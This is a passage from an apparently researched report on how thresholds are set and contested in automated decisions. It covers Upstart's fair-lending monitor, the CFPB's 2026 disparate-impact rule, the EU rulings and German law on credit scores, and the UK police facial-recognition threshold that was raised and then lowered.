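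The law didn't settle how effective an alternative must be. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective", although one judge took this to mean comparable rather than identical. Federal housing rules required only that the alternative be able to serve the lender's interests. The monitor knew of no case directly comparable to Upstart's and conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended using the monitor's method on future models rather than adopting Model 2. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 limit, but not the uncertainty range. To reduce gaps between groups, it planned to use a newer technique that it considered more effective, but mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would usually use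 a more traditional search method. Upstart cited operating costs as the reason for this distinction, which brought back the four-fifths rule as the threshold for using the newer technique.

### The rule of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise the effects test, or disparate impact. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives mainly legal reasons. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that courts should read anti-discrimination laws to cover disparate impact when the text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB found no such wording in the Act and considered the congressional reports from the 1970s too weak to make up for this.

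The CFPB was also concerned that lenders trying to avoid liability for unequal effects might consider race or sex when designing their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent. It thought uncertainty about the effects of new methods might also deter lenders from trying them. An executive order of April 2025 had already told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had stopped using the effects test in supervision and enforcement before the rule took effect.

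The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Opponents argued that the Act's text, the congressional reports and earlier court rulings all supported the test, and that regulators needed it more as lenders adopted complex AI models. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. The CFPB had stated in its proposal that no court had specifically ruled on the question, but Relman Colfax's first report cites a 2009 decision by a federal court in Massachusetts that lists rulings in favour of disparate-impact claims under the Act. In reply to objections about the rule's consequences, the CFPB said that "policy cannot override the law", and it adopted the rule as proposed.

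Opponents of the rule sued on 27 May, but it took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) had said it was unclear whether courts would agree with the CFPB. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A borrower can therefore still sue under the Act and ask a court to recognise the effects test. She is unlikely to win compensation while the rule stands, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

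The test still applies to home loans, because the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the rule will probably matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. The rule doesn't change state laws, and the article points to New Jersey's in particular. The federal test no longer covers Upstart's personal loans, but a state with its own test can still apply it to them.

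### A ratio without a federal duty

The CFPB removed a reason for lenders to calculate these figures, but it repealed no threshold, because the Act never contained 0.80 or 0.90. Mortgage lenders still have a reason to calculate them. A company that uses one model nationwide may also find it simpler to keep testing everywhere than to run a separate programme for the few states with their own disparate-impact laws. A lender that makes only personal loans, and only in states without such laws, can stop testing without breaking any federal rule on disparate impact.

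Some lenders may worry that testing is legally risky. To raise an adverse impact ratio, a lender has to estimate applicants' race and choose between models partly on the basis of those estimates. Relman Colfax considered this lawful if the model itself ignored race. The CFPB now describes attention to protected characteristics as a danger of the effects test, and some commenters asked it to clarify whether lenders may use statistical techniques such as proxy analysis to check their own compliance. A spreadsheet showing that a lender picked Model 2 because it approved more Black applicants was once evidence of good practice, but an opposing lawyer might now present it as evidence of intentional discrimination.

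The duty that remains requires a different test. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a lender that adopts a neutral criterion as a proxy for race still commits intentional discrimination. The monitor also looked for proxies, which are variables that help to predict repayment solely or largely because they are correlated with race. It found no evidence that any single variable in Upstart's model was a proxy, although it couldn't rule out proxies formed by combinations of variables. It also found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants and another model, Model 2, that would have raised it. If the monitor had tested only for proxies, it would have had no reason to look for Model 2.

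### What a refused applicant learns

The 2026 rule did not change the duty to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Failing to reach a qualifying score does not count as a specific reason. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered hers.

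Neither law requires the lender to reveal its cutoff, though it may do so voluntarily. A notice might tell an applicant that she scored 655 on a scale from 300 to 850, and that her card balances were too high and her credit history too short. She would not learn whether the lender's minimum was 660 or 740. If it was 660, she might qualify after paying off one card, but if it was 740, she would probably do better to apply elsewhere. The lender may also have based its decision on a number other than the score in the notice. For example, a lender like those on Upstart's platform may refuse an applicant because the model priced her loan above the lender's maximum rate. European law gives some borrowers a broader right to an explanation.

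A refusal notice also contains nothing about other applicants, so nobody can use it to calculate an adverse impact ratio. Mortgage lenders have to report data on individual applications, including race and sex, so researchers can compare approval rates. Relman Colfax, Upstart and the two advocacy groups jointly recommended similar reporting for personal loans, car loans, credit cards and student loans. Without such reporting, outsiders have to rely on a regulator, a lawsuit or a company that agrees to open its model, as Upstart did.

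Some cutoffs have been public. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, long published a minimum credit score of 620 for loans assessed by its automated underwriting system. In November 2025 it dropped that minimum for new applications, and the system now assesses each borrower's overall risk instead. Someone with a score of 610 and large savings may now qualify, although lenders can still set their own minimum scores. Anyone could look up the old minimum and argue about whether it was too high, but the system's cutoff for acceptable risk is not a single published score.

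## Credit scores in the EU and the right to challenge them

Article 22 of the GDPR can give a refused borrower more than an American refusal notice does. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

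Many lenders buy a score from a credit bureau and compare it with their own cutoff, so it isn't obvious which company made the decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

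The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA. The woman went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held that a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, and that calculation was plainly automated. The Court judged the score's effect on the woman from the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

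The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the lender's refusal were the only step that counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score. The lender might have to, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies. SCHUFA's strongest basis for an exception was a section of German data protection law, but that section regulated only the use of scores, not their creation. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the section was enough to qualify, and the CJEU left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

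### The bureau's score and the lender's cutoff

Suppose Jana Weber wants to borrow €5,000. A credit bureau gives her a score of 664, and her bank has chosen to refuse everyone below 700. She would have got the loan if the bureau had scored her at 700 or the bank had set its cutoff at 664.

The ruling applies to the score of 664. The Court did not discuss how a bank should choose its cutoff, although a score can only be "insufficient" relative to a cutoff.

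Whether the bureau's score falls under Article 22 depends on how the bank uses its cutoff. If a second bank treats 664 as one fact among many and often lends to people below 700, it probably doesn't draw strongly on the score. The same calculation would then count as a decision only when the bureau sends the score to the first bank. Verfassungsblog (2023) makes the related point that the outcome in the SCHUFA case rested on a factual finding about how banks behave. A bureau might find it hard to predict which of its scores the ruling covers, since it may not know how each customer uses them.

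Under the ruling, a bank can't take a credit score outside the rules on automated decisions by having a clerk sign every refusal, if the clerk almost always follows the score.

The bank's own refusal may be a second automated decision if no human was involved. The Court left that open, but the wording of Article 22 seems to cover it. Jana could then ask both the bank and the bureau for an explanation, and ask someone at the bank to review her case.

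### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy enough. The bureau explained that its method had given certain sociodemographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

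An Austrian court held in 2019 that the bureau had not explained enough to the woman. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision thought the bureau had done its duty, although it had told her nothing more. She sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to list what the bureau should disclose. The list included the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

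The CJEU held that the bureau must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and can contest the result. The bureau can't avoid this duty by arguing that the calculation is too complicated. The court did not require the bureau to disclose the formula, and held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be a concise and intelligible explanation.

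The word "actually" matters here because the bureau may have sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed the woman. If it did, she is entitled to see the profile the operator received, and the bureau must explain why the two differ.

The Court held that a bureau that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally excluding access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

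### Can an applicant learn the cutoff?

The judgment does not mention the phone operator's cutoff. In principle, the operator could refuse an applicant with a very good score if its cutoff were high enough, though such a high cutoff would be odd for a €10 contract. The applicant could rule out this explanation only if she knew the cutoff.

She has a reasonable argument for getting the cutoff from the operator. If its system refused her without human involvement, comparing her score with the cutoff was part of the procedure that produced the refusal. Her argument against the bureau is weaker, because the Court described the result to be explained as something "such as a credit profile", and the bureau may not know the operator's cutoff. The operator could also claim that the cutoff is a trade secret, and an authority or court would then have to decide.

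The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find a more practical kind of explanation sufficient, namely telling the applicant to what extent different data would have changed the result. Companies are not all required to do this, but such explanations can reveal a good deal about a cutoff.

Suppose Jana's score is 664, and her bank tells her that its decision would have been the same with one fewer recent credit enquiry but different without her unpaid bill. If she knows that the enquiry lowered her score by 15 points and the bill by 60, she can work out that the bank's cutoff is above 679 and no higher than 724. The bureau alone could tell her only how her score would have changed.

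### Germany's new scoring law

A bill before the Bundestag in 2024 was the first attempt to change German law in response to the SCHUFA ruling. Parliament eventually passed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on 17 April 2026 (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge*, 2026). It took effect on 20 November. The section covers creating scores as well as using them, which addresses the Wiesbaden court's main doubt about the old law.

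The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report, gives the text of the new rules and the reasons for them. Scores may no longer draw on a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts, or on especially sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The remaining data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. The old law let bureaus use addresses as long as they also used other data. The committee thought this did too little to prevent discrimination and was easy to circumvent.

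On request, whoever creates a score must tell the person four things:

- the data and criteria used
- the weights of the criteria that affected the score most
- how informative the score is
- the scores produced and who received them

This duty applies to a bank that calculates its own scores, but not to one that only compares a bureau's score with a cutoff. The list does not include the cutoff.

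People can also contest a decision based on a score, state their view and have a human decide. They exercise these rights against the organisation that took the decision. To estimate the cost, the committee assumed that people make 8 million enquiries a year to credit bureaus, that 5% of them receive something other than a clean report, and that 5% of those contest it. It allowed 15 minutes for each of the resulting 20,000 challenges, including finding the data and writing the reply. That is enough time for a clerk to correct a mistaken entry, but hardly enough to reassess whether a model's score was fair.

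Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, objected to a draft of Section 37a, especially its blanket ban on address data, and argued that the draft failed to create legal certainty. The AfD, an opposition party, argued in committee that the bans would make scores less informative and that consumers would consent to fuller checks to get better terms. Section 37a keeps Article 22's exception for explicit consent, so consumers could do this.

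In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. A bank could then justify automatic refusals more easily, although its customers would keep the right to contest them.

### SCHUFA's published points

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*. The score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria, which SCHUFA chose from about 250 candidates, according to another BIIA article. Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update*, a company blog post, lists maximums of 264 points for having no payment defaults and 69 for the age of the oldest bank contract. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not criteria (Biallo, 2026).

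SCHUFA calls the score completely transparent and says that consumers and companies now see the same number, but for many applications they did not yet. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reported that about 25% of companies had switched from its older industry scores, and SCHUFA expected about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they switch. Jana might therefore see 664 points while her bank refuses her based on an older score that she hasn't seen, much as the Austrian applicant saw a different result from the one that counted against her.

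vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints that advice centres received between March and May. One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but only 695 points. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risks. Someone who wanted to correct how long he had lived at his address had to buy an official certificate first. SCHUFA told another man that his score was correct and could not be changed. vzbv selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

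The 22-year-old's complaint shows a limit of banning particular data. A bureau that ignores age but rewards a long-standing bank account will still tend to give young people fewer points. The address complaint raises a different question, because section 37a does not specify whether time spent at an address counts as address data.

### One refusal challenged in three ways

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish between an applicant's challenges to the facts about her, to the prediction drawn from them, and to the norm behind the decision, which includes how much risk the lender is willing to take. They treat a threshold as the level of risk the decision maker has accepted, and call setting it an ethical decision. They concentrate on the first two kinds of challenge, which hold the lender to its own standard.

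Jana could try all three. The figures are invented.

| What she challenges | What would have to change | Score | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | The bureau deletes another person's unpaid bill | 724 | 700 |
| The prediction | A reviewer at the bank makes an exception | 664 | 700 |
| The norm | The bank accepts more risk from everyone | 664 | 630 |

Jana Weber's strongest challenge is to the data, because the GDPR lets her see her data and have mistakes corrected. The bureau has recorded an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another Jana Weber. Without the bill, her score would be 724, and the bank would be ignoring its own cutoff if it still refused her. If the mistake had lowered her score by only 20 points, she could still have it corrected, but her score would then be 684 and she would not get the loan.

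She can use an explanation of how different data would have changed the result to decide which errors are worth pursuing. Such an explanation does not show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that these explanations can at most reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case, even when they conflict with a correct intuition about how similar people should fare. If the bill were really hers, she would learn from the same explanation only what to pay off before applying again.

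Suppose the bill is hers and all her data are correct. The prediction can still depend on the many choices developers make that the evidence doesn't settle, such as the random starting point for training. With different choices, they could have built other models that predict repayment equally well. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be told how often such models disagree about them.

Suppose 100 equally good models assess Jana, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve her. Either 70 or 30 of them are wrong, depending on whether approval or refusal is the right decision on her data, so a model picked at random has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong about her. That figure applies to the bank's model only if the bank had no good reason to prefer that model. The disagreement gives Jana grounds for a closer look, but it does not prove that she should get the loan, since most of the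 models would also refuse her.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles Jana to this information, because it requires companies to minimise errors. Neither CJEU ruling goes that far. Section 37a requires the bureau to explain how informative her score is, and the committee suggests using a Gini coefficient for this. The coefficient summarises how well the scores rank all borrowers, so a bureau could report a high value even if equally good models gave Jana very different scores.

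New evidence is probably more use to Jana. She might show the bank a permanent employment contract that the score doesn't take into account, as the man with €300,000 could show his savings. Article 22 gives her the right to express her view and to have a human intervene. The reviewer must consider what she submits but doesn't have to agree that it outweighs the score. If he agrees, Jana gets her loan, but the next applicant with 664 points and no such contract is still refused.

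**The norm.** Finally, suppose Jana accepts the data and the prediction. People with 664 points repay 87% of the time, and the bank's cutoff of 700 corresponds to 90%. By the cost rule, that cutoff makes sense if the bank loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Jana objects that the bank has counted only its own money. If refusing a reliable borrower harms her as much as it costs the bank, the cutoff should be 9 / (9 + 2), or about 82%, and she would qualify. (This leaves out the harm that a default does to the borrower.)

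Many others could make the same objection. Of 1,000 applicants with her score, about 870 would repay, but they can't prove it in advance. Correcting data doesn't help applicants whose records are accurate, and a reviewer has no reason to make an exception for those with no new information to offer.

Neither ruling gives Jana a right to make the bank lower its cutoff. She would have a stronger case if the cutoff had discriminatory effects, which the CJEU said a national law authorising automated decisions must guard against. German credit law also limits how far the bank could lower the cutoff, because since November it may lend to consumers only if they are "likely" to meet their obligations. Parliament did not define "likely" as a percentage. The rule restricts overly free lending, but Jana can't use it to challenge a bank that requires a 90% probability of repayment.

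Parliament did change the norm in one respect when it decided that nobody's address may count against them. This limits which facts a score may use, and every applicant benefits without having to file a challenge. Each bank still decides how many points an applicant needs.

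## A British police face-search threshold that was raised and then lowered

In autumn 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold on a national face-search system because it wrongly picked out people from some groups more often than others. They lowered it again the following month because forces were getting fewer leads. The record of why they moved the threshold is unusually clear, because the UK's national measurement laboratory had tested the software at several settings and journalists obtained the police chiefs' account of the decision.

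### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, photographs police take of people they detain. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, can compare it with all of these images. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live cameras that scan people in the street. Police run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

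The software, made by Cognitec, scores how closely each custody image resembles the suspect's picture. Two settings determine which candidates the officer sees: the maximum number of candidates and the threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. The scores are not calibrated probabilities, so the cost rule can't be used to set the threshold.

A trained operator then compares the faces by eye. She passes any match she confirms to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

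### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search about 180,000 real custody images, split equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. The database held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any candidate above the threshold was therefore the wrong person. The false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one candidate.

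With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it would also return candidates when the suspect isn't in the database, and all of them would be wrong.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
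| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Press reports quoted the figures of 5.5%, 4.0% and 0.04%, which hold only at a threshold of 0.8. At that setting, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so women account for nearly all of the Black figure. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%). The white figure of 0.04% has a standard error as large as itself, so the exact ratio between it and 5.5% is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

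At a threshold of 0.9 the false positives disappeared, but the software missed people from some groups more often than others. It found 98% of the Asian, 91% of the white and 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the database.

### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

The software tends to give two strangers a higher similarity score if they are both, for example, young Black women than if they are both older white men. More pairs of strangers from the first group therefore score above any given threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, Black women had a false positive rate of 9.9%. The rate for white men came close to that, at 8.4%, only when the laboratory lowered the threshold to 0.7.

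Police could even out the rates by using a different threshold for each group. But they would first have to guess an unknown person's race and sex from a photograph, and then openly apply different rules by race. Raising the threshold for everyone avoids both problems, but the search then misses more suspects.

A false match harms someone other than the person in the suspect's photograph. That person is in the database because police once detained him or her, and usually belongs to the same group as the suspect. When the laboratory weighted its searches equally across the six groups, Black women made up 20% of the top-ranked wrong candidates with no threshold and 37% with a threshold of 0.7. But the threshold also meant that only about a third of the searches returned anyone, so a Black woman was the top wrong candidate in about 13 of every 100 searches instead of 20.

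These rates don't carry over directly to the real database, which is about 100 times as large and contains many more people who might resemble a suspect. It also has a different mix of people. In arrest figures the laboratory cites, Black women make up about 1% of the six groups and white men 69%. If custody images follow the same proportions, the real database has about six times as many images of Black women as the test, but more than 400 times as many of white men. With photographs of equal quality, both groups would probably have higher false positive rates than in the test, and the gap between them might be narrower.

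### The higher threshold and its reversal

Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, the journalism unit of a civil liberties group. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in a written parliamentary answer, *Police* (2026), that the Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 and that its ministers first heard of the bias in October.

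Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that wrong matches were more likely when the suspect was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, and Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal the week after.

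POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, counted 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, about 21,000 a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches with a possible match from about 11,800 to 2,900 a month.

The number of real leads the police lost can't be worked out from the two published percentages. In 100 searches, 56 would return candidates at the lower threshold and 14 at the higher one. If 20 of the 56 lists and 12 of the 14 included the right person, raising the threshold would lose the police 8 real leads and spare them 34 lists made up entirely of the wrong people. If 45 of the 56 and 13 of the 14 included the right person, the police would lose 32 real leads and avoid only 10 such lists.

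The laboratory's results don't settle the matter either. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in the test lost only about 7% of the correct matches, whereas the police lost three-quarters of their possible matches. Most of those may have been wrong, or blurred crime-scene pictures may score much lower than the volunteers' photographs even when the match is right. The laboratory warned that scores vary with image quality and that a threshold might need tuning to the pictures in use. To find out which explanation was correct, the NPCC could have checked how many of a sample of the lost candidates were the person police were looking for.

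### The police case and the equality duty

In the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the NPCC accepted that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias. But it reported "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit". There is a reasonable argument for a lower threshold if people check every result, because an operator can reject a wrong candidate in a few minutes, while a missed match may leave a violent offender unidentified.

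The argument depends on how well operators check the software's matches. The software picks out strangers because they look like the suspect, so operators have to reject the people they are most likely to confuse with him. In 2025 the Home Office said these checks had always been in place and that police had reissued their training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system.

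The inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises their findings and The Guardian's coverage, says some investigators did not know the results were intelligence rather than evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposes people who shouldn't be in the database to false matches.

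As of November 2025, the NPCC had received no reports from forces of wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members hold forces to account, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", as DIGIT reported.

The Public Sector Equality Duty requires public authorities to have "due regard" to equality in their work. It sets no maximum gap between groups and no benchmark like the one US lenders apply to the adverse impact ratio. A police force can therefore comply while accepting some inequality, provided it has properly considered the effect and the alternatives. The NPCC clearly knew that lowering the threshold would bring back the bias, so its legal position probably depends on whether it seriously considered other options, such as an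 intermediate threshold or a higher threshold for clear photographs only.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. "Convenience" understates the police's case, since victims of crime also have an interest in the searches. But to make that case, the NPCC would need evidence that police missed real suspects at the higher threshold, and a fall in possible matches is poor evidence of that.

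### What the regulator and the public were not told

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. The deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

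The threshold is not public, and the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what it was. The Home Office said that, at the police's operational setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of the laboratory's searches. In the laboratory's results, the rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office said these differences arose "in a limited set of circumstances".

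Police are more open about live cameras. According to POST, some live systems use a threshold of 0.6, and 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Scores from different software aren't comparable, so 0.6 is not necessarily laxer than 0.8. The law doesn't set the threshold for live cameras either. The College of Policing, the professional body for police, asks forces to keep false alerts to "an acceptable level", according to guidance quoted in Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*.

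### New software and a promised law in 2026

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in the laboratory's tests, the new algorithm found every volunteer in the database and produced no false positives for any group across a range of thresholds. If crime-scene pictures give similar results, police would no longer have to choose between finding suspects and treating groups equally. That is far from certain, because the laboratory used a similar set of test images for both algorithms. More generally, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persist in the US government's latest tests of face-recognition software, although these tests compare pairs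 of photographs rather than searching a database.

The new software was due to come into use in 2026, but in November the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that forces could adopt it from 2027, and called it "without bias". The department's earlier *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests said only that some settings produced no significant differences between groups. It added that the police could consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". The police could therefore lower the new threshold, as they did the old one, if forces again complain of too few leads.

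The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, published in March 2026, described an "ongoing dialogue" with the Home Office about the bias and said that all forces should test routinely for discriminatory results. The ICO later reported on audits of five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* notes that forces complied less well with data protection law in retrospective searches than in live ones.

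Parliament has not yet changed the law. When the government opened a consultation in December 2025, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) acknowledged that police relied on common law powers and a "patchwork" of equality, human rights and data protection laws. On 4 November 2026 the government promised a statutory framework, a code of practice and mandatory independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The announcement did not specify who would set match thresholds.

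William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable and how national technical standards would emerge. When he published the statement on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

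## Arguments about who may set the number

William Webster's question about who should decide applies well beyond face search. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can set a standard of proof without making a moral judgment. Lawyers have argued about when a number inside a government program counts as a rule and therefore requires public notice.

### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid ethical judgments in their work. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call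 the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

The same point follows algebraically from the cost rule for thresholds, since nobody can calculate the threshold without saying how bad each error is. Freiesleben and colleagues apply the idea to a school that uses software to detect cheating. Even if the school follows its own threshold perfectly, people can still object that it accepts too high a risk of accusing innocent students.

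Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others act on it. His best argument was that people with different things at stake rely on the same hypothesis. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine needs to be more certain that it is safe than a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey. A single verdict from the laboratory wouldn't suit both of them, but each could apply their own standard to a reported probability.

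Jeffrey's reply separates the person who estimates the probability from the person who decides how to act on it. Credit scoring is sometimes organised this way, with a bureau supplying the score and each bank choosing its own cutoff. But someone still has to decide how a system turns the probability into an action. Instagram either shows a comment normally or hides it, and if nobody at Meta chooses the threshold, the software will use whatever default its developers left in it.

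The probability may also depend on value judgments. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) made the point more concrete with studies in which pathologists disagreed about which liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than counting them as harmless does.

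Which posts a classifier hides depends on how its annotators were told to handle doubtful cases, as well as on the threshold. Suppose 1,000 posts are ambiguous insults. Annotators told to mark a post as abusive when in doubt label 600 of them abusive, while annotators told to give the writer the benefit of the doubt label 300. A classifier trained on the first set of labels could score each of these posts at about 0.6, and one trained on the second set at about 0.3. Both would be calibrated to their own labels, but with a threshold of 0.5, the first would hide all 1,000 posts and the second would hide none.

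Rudner's argument seems sound for any system that acts automatically. But it shows only that someone makes a value judgment, not who is entitled to make it. A woman deciding whether to take a drug to prevent breast cancer can reasonably choose her own threshold, because either kind of error would mainly harm her. A bank has some claim to choose how much of its own money to risk. The police have a weaker claim to choose alone, because the people they wrongly question bear much of the harm and never agreed to it.

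### When a number is a rule

For government agencies, the law partly settles who may set the number. The US Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposal and consider comments before it binds the public with a new rule. The agency can skip this for "interpretive rules", which explain what an existing law means, and for general statements of policy.

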